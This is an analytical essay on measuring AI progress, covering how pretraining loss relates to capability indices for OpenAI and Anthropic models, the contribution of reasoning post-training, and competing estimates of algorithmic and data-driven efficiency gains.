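| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
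| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. The score rose by 10.5 points across the three Claude models, which have the same loss to three decimal places.

GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how little that 0.002 could explain. OpenAI built it mainly by scaling up pretraining, and it doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score is 10 points higher. If the whole 10 points came from the lower loss, a drop of 0.002 would be worth

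10 × 0.002 / 0.028 ≈ 0.7 points

out of the 22. OpenAI had probably also improved its post-training between the two releases, which would make the true figure smaller still.

GPT-4.5 doesn't fit the ranking either. It predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan makes this objection to Pachocki's proposal. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a low loss usually guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't set a maximum. A base model that predicts well should be fairly capable even after modest post-training, but its loss doesn't show how much further reinforcement learning could improve it.

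### How many years of progress

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 is worth

(149 − 127) / 14 ≈ 1.6 years

of frontier progress, or about 19 months. OpenAI took 11 months to make it.

This calculation divides a difference on Anthropic's index by a rate from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's scores for both models give a gain of 18.3 points, or 1.3 years. The intervals around those scores are wide, especially for GPT-4o. The gain is 1.0 years between the closest ends of the two intervals and 1.7 years between the furthest ends, although the real uncertainty is probably smaller than that.

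Dividing OpenAI's gain by the frontier rate is partly circular, because o1 and o3 are among the models that set that rate. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by a pseudonymous writer on AI, breaks the index down by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025. For a time, frontier progress was therefore nearly the same as OpenAI's progress.

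The rate of progress without reasoning training is a better baseline for judging what that training added. Epoch AI puts progress among models that don't use long reasoning at 6 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 22 points would have taken 3.7 years, and one of 18.3 points about 3 years. The Claude gain would have taken 21 months at this rate and 9 months at the faster one. Most of that gain, 7.6 points, came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model with an extended reasoning mode.

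### What changed besides the base model

Nearly equal loss rules out the possibility that these gains came from the later models learning in pretraining to predict this kind of text much better. The base models could still differ, since two base models can predict OpenAI's code equally well while one has learned more chemistry. The compute used to train them could differ too, because a developer with better data or methods can reach the same loss with fewer operations.

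After pretraining, OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, using new questions and new ways of checking answers, and o3 could use tools such as web search while reasoning. The compute for this training also grew, perhaps tenfold from o1 to o3. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed, so they are much better evidence that the gain came from post-training than that it came from better data or needed little compute.

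Thinking time also accounts for part of the gain. o1 and o3 may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and their index scores include any improvement that results. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, this written reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity. A model that uses its reasoning better can therefore score higher on the index with the same loss.

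Models with public weights allow narrower comparisons. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length. Epoch AI scores them at 139.0 and 144.8. The gap of nearly 6 points reflects differences in training as well as thinking time, but it is a useful indication of how much long reasoning added when both versions had up-to-date post-training.

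DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, and Epoch AI scores them at 133.1 and 139.7. The 6.6-point gain equals almost half a year of progress at the faster rate, and DeepSeek's post-training for R1-Zero and R1 took about 5.5 per cent as many chip-hours as pretraining. So a sizeable gain at equal loss can need little extra training compute. But this gain was only a little over a third of the one from GPT-4o to o3 on the same index, and OpenAI may have used much more compute to achieve the rest.

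The six models with matched losses amount to only about two independent observations, because they come from two companies and each company's models share one level of loss. Kaplan also chose them to illustrate an argument against relying on loss.

OpenAI's full series suggests that the pattern is more general. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. It concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.3. The post also describes GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 as similar in loss, but they are 21 points apart on the index.

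### Measuring the same effect in open models

An analysis of open models, whose weights anyone can download, gives a larger sample and a way to separate the two sources of progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion parameters to a trillion. He measured how well each one's base model predicted text, adjusting for the different ways the models divide text into tokens. All the text was newer than the models' training data. He then fitted a straight-line formula,

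ECI = a + b·L + c·t

where L is the base model's loss, t is the date on which the finished model came out, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the data. The coefficient c gives the yearly improvement among models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52 per cent

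of that pace remained when loss didn't improve at all. The interval for this share runs from 35 to 75 per cent.

About half of recent progress in open models therefore seems to come from something other than better prediction by the base model. The formula doesn't identify the cause, which could be better rewards, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or, for open models, distillation. A developer can raise its model's score by training on answers from a stronger closed model, without improving the base model. As the closed models improved, the formula would attribute the resulting gains to the date. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

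His share is also lower than the GPT-4o comparison would suggest, since almost all of the gain there came at equal loss. All 19 of his models already reason at length, so his data leave out the initial jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1, which may partly explain the lower share.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

If post-training can add this much, a company may do better to train a smaller base model and post-train it for longer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI did this with GPT-5. Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released just over five months earlier. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

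Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Its illustration uses round costs:

| Approach | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
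| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The total falls about ninefold with no change in performance. These figures aren't estimates of what OpenAI paid. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 may have cost somewhat less than xAI's Grok 4, which it puts at roughly $500 million. It also warns that the tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

The saving doesn't explain why OpenAI used a smaller model instead of applying the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes the choice to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model is slower and more expensive to test, because the model has to work through every practice task, and someone has to design the tasks first. Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI probably scaled post-training as far as its data and schedule allowed on a model of manageable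 size, which would also be cheaper to run for customers.

Epoch AI counts only the final training run. It estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, much of it for experiments. OpenAI shifted spending to work that a training-compute threshold doesn't cover.

GPT-5 was the most extreme case of a wider slowdown in the growth of training compute among the best models. According to Epoch AI, most of them in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but some of the resulting models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat rivals trained with less. On Epoch AI's index, o3 is about 21 points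 above GPT-4, although the two used similar amounts of training compute.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because reasoning training was growing so fast that companies would soon have to raise their whole training budgets to keep expanding it. It forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but said a shortage of good pretraining data or practice environments might prevent this.

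OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a score of 166. The forecast is unresolved because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute. The loss data support the forecast indirectly, since GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 is far below GPT-4.5's 0.876, as one would expect from a much larger pretraining run. But better data and methods could also have lowered the loss, and Anthropic's disclosure in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP shows that a company can reach the frontier without a record-breaking run.

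### Pretraining speeds up again

Up to the end of 2025, OpenAI's loss barely moved while its models improved a great deal. In 2026, the loss began to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's series of 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one from November. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The unreleased model's loss is lower still, at 0.732.

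METR's later range for the multiple is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. Even the low end is a large change, so the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is a poor guide to OpenAI's progress in 2026, when pretraining was contributing heavily again.

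Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up at the same point, although one would expect better base models to make better finished ones. On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a short note that had less review than METR's full reports. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as well as in how well their base models predict text. Better use of additional tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two abilities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Both indices let models use as many output tokens as they need, so they combine the two effects.

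Suppose, using invented numbers, that lower pretraining loss adds 2 points to the index in one year and better use of long reasoning adds 12. The next year, lower loss adds 9 and reasoning adds 5. The index rises by 14 points both years, even though the contribution from pretraining has more than quadrupled. If something like this happened at OpenAI, a steady trend in the index would hide a large change in where the progress came from.

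Anthropic's figures for 2026 also suggest that both sources matter. The table gives the ones that 机器之心 reports, in order of loss.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
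| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Models with lower loss generally score higher here. But Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, while Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points with a drop in loss more than five times as large. The internal model from August has almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scores 3.6 points lower.

None of this shows that compute is driving the recent gains, because pretraining loss can also fall when a developer uses better data or a better design. Raschka reads OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining never stopped improving, but says he would still like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Neither company has published such a plot.

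### Whether the bend is real

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Ivanov describes one version of the criticism. OpenAI measured loss on code, which developers have emphasised more in recent training, so the loss could fall quickly even if the models weren't getting much better at predicting text in general. The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges.

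Ivanov measured loss separately on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the three sets of results moved closely together across his 19 models. He takes this as a sign that the choice of code matters little. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence is indirect, since OpenAI's models weren't in his sample and OpenAI may have changed its data mix more sharply than the open developers did. Don't Worry About the Vase considers Ord's explanation possible but doubts it.

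The same post raises a second problem, which is that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could have made the break look bigger. If the newer system splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, the average loss per token goes up. GPT-4o and its successors would then look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were, and the years before 2026 would look flatter. This shouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 if all three use the newer system.

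Anthropic's series is a partial check because it uses different code and models. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. The published values are consistent with this. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. From April to the unreleased November model, it fell at about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. The change is smaller if only released models are counted, the lowest loss among them being Fable 5.2's 0.237. Some acceleration at both companies is therefore plausible, but Anthropic's figures don't support a sevenfold acceleration across the industry.

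OpenAI's recent history may account for much of the difference. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that the break matches what was already public. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the base model it finished around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then quickly trained a few larger models with computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

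The backlog account and a lasting acceleration lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should return to a slower decline once it has used up the backlog. Pachocki expects otherwise, saying that a similar avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027 and that models should gain further transformative abilities as loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the 0.732 of OpenAI's unreleased November model, loss would reach that range in two to four months at the rate METR measured after February, and in about a year and a half to two and a half years at the earlier rate.

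## Attempts to measure how much progress is due to algorithms and data

The loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show that a lot of capability came from something other than better text prediction, but they don't show how much compute this saved. Other researchers have tried to estimate the saving as a yearly rate, and their central estimates run from under 2 to about 60. At a rate of 2, a developer needs half as much training compute as a year earlier to reach the same capability, and at 60 only a sixtieth. People usually call this algorithmic progress, although it also includes better data.

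### Fitting performance against compute and date

The basic method takes a large set of models, finds the training compute, release date and score of each, and fits a formula such as

S = k · log₁₀ C + m · t + b

where S is the score, C is training compute and t is the date in years. The coefficient k is the number of points that ten times more compute adds, and m is the number of points that models gain each year at the same compute. To get the same score a year later, a developer can cut log₁₀ C by m/k, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of

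g = 10^(m/k)

If ten times more compute adds 10 points to a score and a year of better methods adds 5, then a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by g = 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Ivanov's analysis of open models used the same kind of formula, with pretraining loss in place of compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate, for Epoch AI. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and used each one's loss on standard sets of Wikipedia and newspaper text. Their preferred formula was, in essence,

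L = A / (N · e^(n(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D · e^(d(Y − Y₀)))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A, B, α and β describe how loss falls as the model and its training set grow. n and d are the rates at which better methods reduce the numbers of parameters and tokens needed to reach a given loss. Compute is about 6ND, so the two reductions multiply, and the compute needed for that loss halves every ln 2 / (n + d) years.

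The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate means that the requirement fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers round to 3. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. The compute that developers used grew about a millionfold over the same years. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grew by about 10.3 orders of magnitude, of which the growth in compute supplied 6, or 58 per cent. A separate calculation of average contributions to the fall in loss attributed 60 to 95 per cent to compute.

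Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000 literally, because nothing in their data showed a gain of even 10,000 times. They also noted that better methods and larger runs arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If log₁₀ C had grown by exactly c a year for every model, the first formula would become S = (kc + m)t plus a constant, and only the sum kc + m could be estimated from the data. Any split between compute and methods therefore depends on models that depart from the trend, such as small recent ones.

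### Newer estimates

In 2025, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind replaced loss with a broader measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

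score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where a sets how sharply the score rises. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the fit can compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both. The study then estimated the yearly fall in compute in three ways, with central results of 6, 10 and 20 times.

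Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, used a more direct method. For each level of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of the line through those models is the rate at which the training compute needed to reach that level fell. His data covered March 2023 to September 2025.

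The rate varied enormously with the score. The compute needed fell by a factor of 8.6 a year for a score of 20, 17 for a score of 30 and nearly 30,000 for a score of 45. The median across score levels was 16, and an average using Scher's weights was 57. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much compute to train and scored higher.

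Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey from February 2026, collects these estimates, and the table uses its figures. The researcher who wrote it also led both of Epoch AI's studies.

| Method | Fall in compute per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to text-prediction loss, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Common benchmark scale, compute effect taken from selected model families | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
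| Common benchmark scale, ordinary regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Common benchmark scale, cheapest model at each level | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Artificial Analysis index, cheapest model at each level | 16 times (median) | 2 to 200 (author's overall view) |

The range for the first row is much wider than in the original paper because Epoch AI recalculated it with newer data. The survey's own best guess, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

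### Why the estimates differ so widely

Much of the spread comes from how little data there is on the effect of compute alone. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods. According to Scher, the main estimate on the common benchmark scale takes k from just 12 models, in three generations of Meta's Llama. Small errors in k have large effects on g because k appears in an exponent. In the earlier example, halving k from 10 to 5 raises g from 3.2 to 10.

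Using the model trained with the least compute at each level avoids k but is sensitive to unusual models. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that this happened because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because methods improved tenfold in that week. When a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model largely determined the results, Scher removed both. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16.

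Estimates also depend on the performance level chosen as the target. An earlier study found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made methods look less important, since old models could reach it with a little more compute. If the target is so hard that no realistic amount of compute would get an old model there, the calculation attributes nearly all the progress to better methods.

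The high and low estimates also measure different things. Scher measures catching up to a level that someone has already reached. A follower can train on the leader's outputs, copy published methods and skip approaches that failed. Gains from these shortcuts don't show how much further a frontier company's next model will get. Scher includes distilled models because he is interested in how fast abilities spread. The main analysis on the common benchmark scale excludes them where they can be identified.

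His rates also leave out some compute. He counts only pretraining compute, which he thinks is at least 90 per cent of the total for most of his models. He uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort, so some of the apparent saving in training compute has moved to the compute used for each answer. In his check, the smaller Qwen model has a similar price per token to the larger one but costs more to use because it generates many more tokens.

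Close agreement between estimates can be misleading when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates: Epoch AI's factor of 3 per year, a guess of 4 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and a factor of 3 based on falling prices for open models. The last concerns the cost of running models, so its match with the other two is a coincidence.

### Improvements that help more in large runs

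All the formulas so far assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training small models from scratch with old and new methods. Researchers at MIT started from a modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and reversed improvements such as newer activation functions and optimisers. Most individual changes saved less than half the compute, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes since the LSTM, the main design before the transformer, implies a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but together the changes reduced it by a factor of only 7.9.

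The move from the LSTM to the transformer behaved differently. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a moderate loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew as the runs got larger. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, gives these gains:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
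| Better division of compute between parameters and training text | 3.7 times |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The second row also depends on scale. Advice from 2020 favoured very large models trained on relatively little text, but a 2022 study, known as Chinchilla, found that developers should increase parameters and text in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in small runs and diverge in large ones. The first two rows together make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is 2.1 times a year, somewhat below Epoch AI's estimate of 3.

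These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the scale in the table. An earlier version of the paper extended the curves to about 10^23 FLOP and got a total above 20,000, which some later articles still quote. The MIT researchers also warn that better tuning might have helped the LSTM, a design that few people have tried to scale.

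If they are broadly right, there is no single correct way to divide progress between algorithms and compute. Suppose a new design multiplies effective compute by 2 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by 50 in a run of 10^23 FLOP. Starting from the old design in the smaller run, scaling up alone multiplies effective compute by 1,000, and switching designs alone multiplies it by 2. Doing both multiplies it by 50,000, which is 25 times the product of the separate gains. That extra factor of 25 requires both the new design and the larger run, so a researcher could credit it to either.

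The usual model sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which capability equals whichever of the two is smaller, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Raising A from 5 to 50 with T fixed at 10 increases capability tenfold in the usual model but only doubles it in the alternative.

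The measured rate also depends on the starting point. The MIT researchers consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant, because the researchers assume that a mixture of experts always saves a factor of 2 in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* questions that assumption. It cites one study that puts the saving at a factor of 7 for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and another that puts it at a factor of 20 for a run of 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the saving, but both find that it grows with compute.

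Forethought, a research group that studies the possible effects of advanced AI, also used the earlier version of the MIT paper to estimate progress without any growth in compute. When training runs grew as they did historically, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With runs held at 10^18 FLOP, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of this smaller improvement still came from the one-off switch to the transformer.

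### Davidson's argument about the size of the effect

This matters most for the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. Many models of this process depend on r, the ratio of the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to that of research effort. If the measured efficiency gains relied on ever larger training runs, the resulting estimate of r is too high for a scenario where compute stays fixed.

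Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but argues that the correction is probably small. He guesses that AI companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's, and illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is

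10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

To remove the effect of scaling up, the company should test the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. The correction is about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters for r.

The correction is modest because last year's methods already include the transformer and every other old improvement that helps more at larger scale. Both sides of the comparison benefit from those, so only the new methods can inflate the result. A comparison with an LSTM, by contrast, counts the transformer's growing advantage as new progress each year. Forethought's calculation uses that kind of baseline, and holding compute fixed halves its logarithmic gain.

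Davidson's reasoning is sound for yearly comparisons, but he can't show from his numbers that the effect is small. A company whose main discovery of the year was something like the transformer would need a larger correction. He asks companies to publish the results that would settle how large the effect is. They could collect these by training models with this year's methods at last year's scale. Published estimates such as Epoch AI's from 2024 cover a decade or more and need a larger correction in any case.

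### How much of the progress is better data

In its survey, Epoch AI doubts that algorithms alone explain such fast rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs aren't that different. Training data changed a great deal over that period, and the 2024 study couldn't separate better data from better use of the same data.

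Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the gain came from targeting training text at abilities people value. He suspects that Llama 2 could answer more questions than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam. Nobody tests for this knowledge, so dropping the text that contains it looks like pure progress. He also cites the annual revenue of the data-labelling firms Scale AI and Surge AI, about $1 billion each. This spending shows that developers expect data to help, but it is weaker evidence than a measured result.

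A controlled test has to hold the model and compute fixed while changing the data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did this for pretraining. They chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 pair was GPT-2's recipe and a set of pages linked on Reddit, and the 2025 pair was the OLMo-2 recipe and UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web collection. They trained models on all 49 combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Loss would not have been a useful measure because it depends on the collection of text.

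At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, since adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The compute savings overlap more than that suggests. Patel and Han's combined estimate is a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the two separate savings gives about 44.

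The experiment gives good evidence that data mattered more than recipes in small runs, on that kind of test. It probably understates how much recipes matter at the frontier, where much of their value lies in keeping very large training runs stable and affordable. It may also overstate the importance of data, because poor text harms small models more than large ones, which have capacity to spare, and because strict filtering leaves a large run with too little data. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows and that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter.

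Other evidence on pretraining data points to a smaller effect. The MIT researchers review a large 2024 comparison, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, whose creators credited their new dataset with a tenfold saving. Most of the older web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of 3 of one another. In Patel and Han's own series, newer datasets aren't always better. The Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older Reddit-based set, probably because the tests favor ordinary English prose. A programming test could easily have reversed that order.

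For post-training, the closest equivalents are the s1 and OpenThoughts experiments. Careful data selection beat random choice by 13 points on AIME in s1 and by 4 to 6 points on average in OpenThoughts. These gains are hard to convert into a yearly rate because neither group measured how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement.

Epoch AI's survey concludes that data and scale-dependent improvements were both important, but that neither clearly explains the fastest estimates of progress. It favours data as the explanation for the year before February 2026, when models improved a lot without much growth in training compute. If training runs hardly grew, they can't have revealed benefits of older methods that appear only at larger scale.

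### What post-training can reach at a given pretraining compute

Instead of measuring a yearly rate, one can ask how well the best post-trained models do for their pretraining compute, and whether that ceiling rises over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing results from a public leaderboard for open models and tested some 2,400 more models themselves. For each test, they estimated the score that only 2 per cent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve,

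q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

where z is log₁₀ of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest value of the curve, H is its height, and a and β set its position and steepness. They then fitted the curve to one period and checked it against models from the next, in three steps up to March 2025.

| Test | Ceiling at 10^24 FLOP (%) | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8 | Rose somewhat |
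| BBH (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 70.0 | Held |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56.3 | Held |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9 | Rose |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5 | Held |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 42.4 | Held |

On the four tests where the ceiling held, the share of newer models below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This standard is fairly loose, since the share above the curve could double from 2 to 4 per cent and still meet it. But the old curves also held for the additional models, released as late as March 2026, again with mathematics as the main exception. A check for leaked exam questions, based on 90 models' results on AIME 2025, found no clear sign that leaks had inflated the scores.

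Base models already scored close to the ceiling on knowledge (MMLU-Pro) but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Post-training therefore improved mathematics and instruction following a lot and knowledge only a little, much as phi-4 and the s1 experiments would suggest.

The leaderboard's scoring method may explain part of this pattern. On the four tests with a stable ceiling, the software compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, so the model can't reason in writing first. Models write out answers only on MATH and IFEval, the two tests where the ceiling moved. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model, which could reason at length, scored 62.1 per cent on the Diamond subset of GPQA with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining. The comparison is rough because the questions and the compute both differ, but 42.4 per cent looks more like a limit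 on answering without written reasoning than on what post-training can achieve in science.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro. They also find that the ceiling for a given amount of compute rose mainly among models with the most compute. The findings are compatible because developers now train small models on far more text. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so even a small model can use a lot of compute.

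Pretraining compute still predicted the ceiling better than it predicted base models' scores, which were often lower for a larger model than for a smaller one. But the ceiling describes only the open models on the leaderboard. A new training method could raise it even if nothing in the older data suggested a rise, as reasoning training seems to have done in mathematics.

### The compute behind better recipes

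The estimates above count the compute used to train a model, but not the compute used to find out how to train it. Developers find better training methods by running many experiments, and at MiniMax and Z.ai this research took more compute than the final training runs.

Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP on trials to find a recipe three times as efficient as its old one, then trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. The usual methods would measure a threefold algorithmic gain. But the developer has used 4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and a single run of that size with the old recipe would have produced a better model. If the developer trains five such models with the new recipe, it uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP including the trials, while training five equally good models with the old recipe would take 15 × 10^25. Whether the new recipe saves compute therefore depends on how often the developer uses it, just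 as a teacher model's share of the compute depends on how many students it trains.

Experiment compute also makes the statistics harder to interpret. Companies with larger training runs have usually had more compute for experiments too, and both have grown over time. When a formula includes only training compute and date, the date coefficient m includes whatever the extra experiments contributed. That coefficient could fall if companies stopped adding chips, even if their researchers worked just as hard. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* accounts for this by modelling software progress as the product of two inputs, research labour and experiment compute. It assumes that half of recent progress came from software, but the evidence for that share is no better than for the estimates above.

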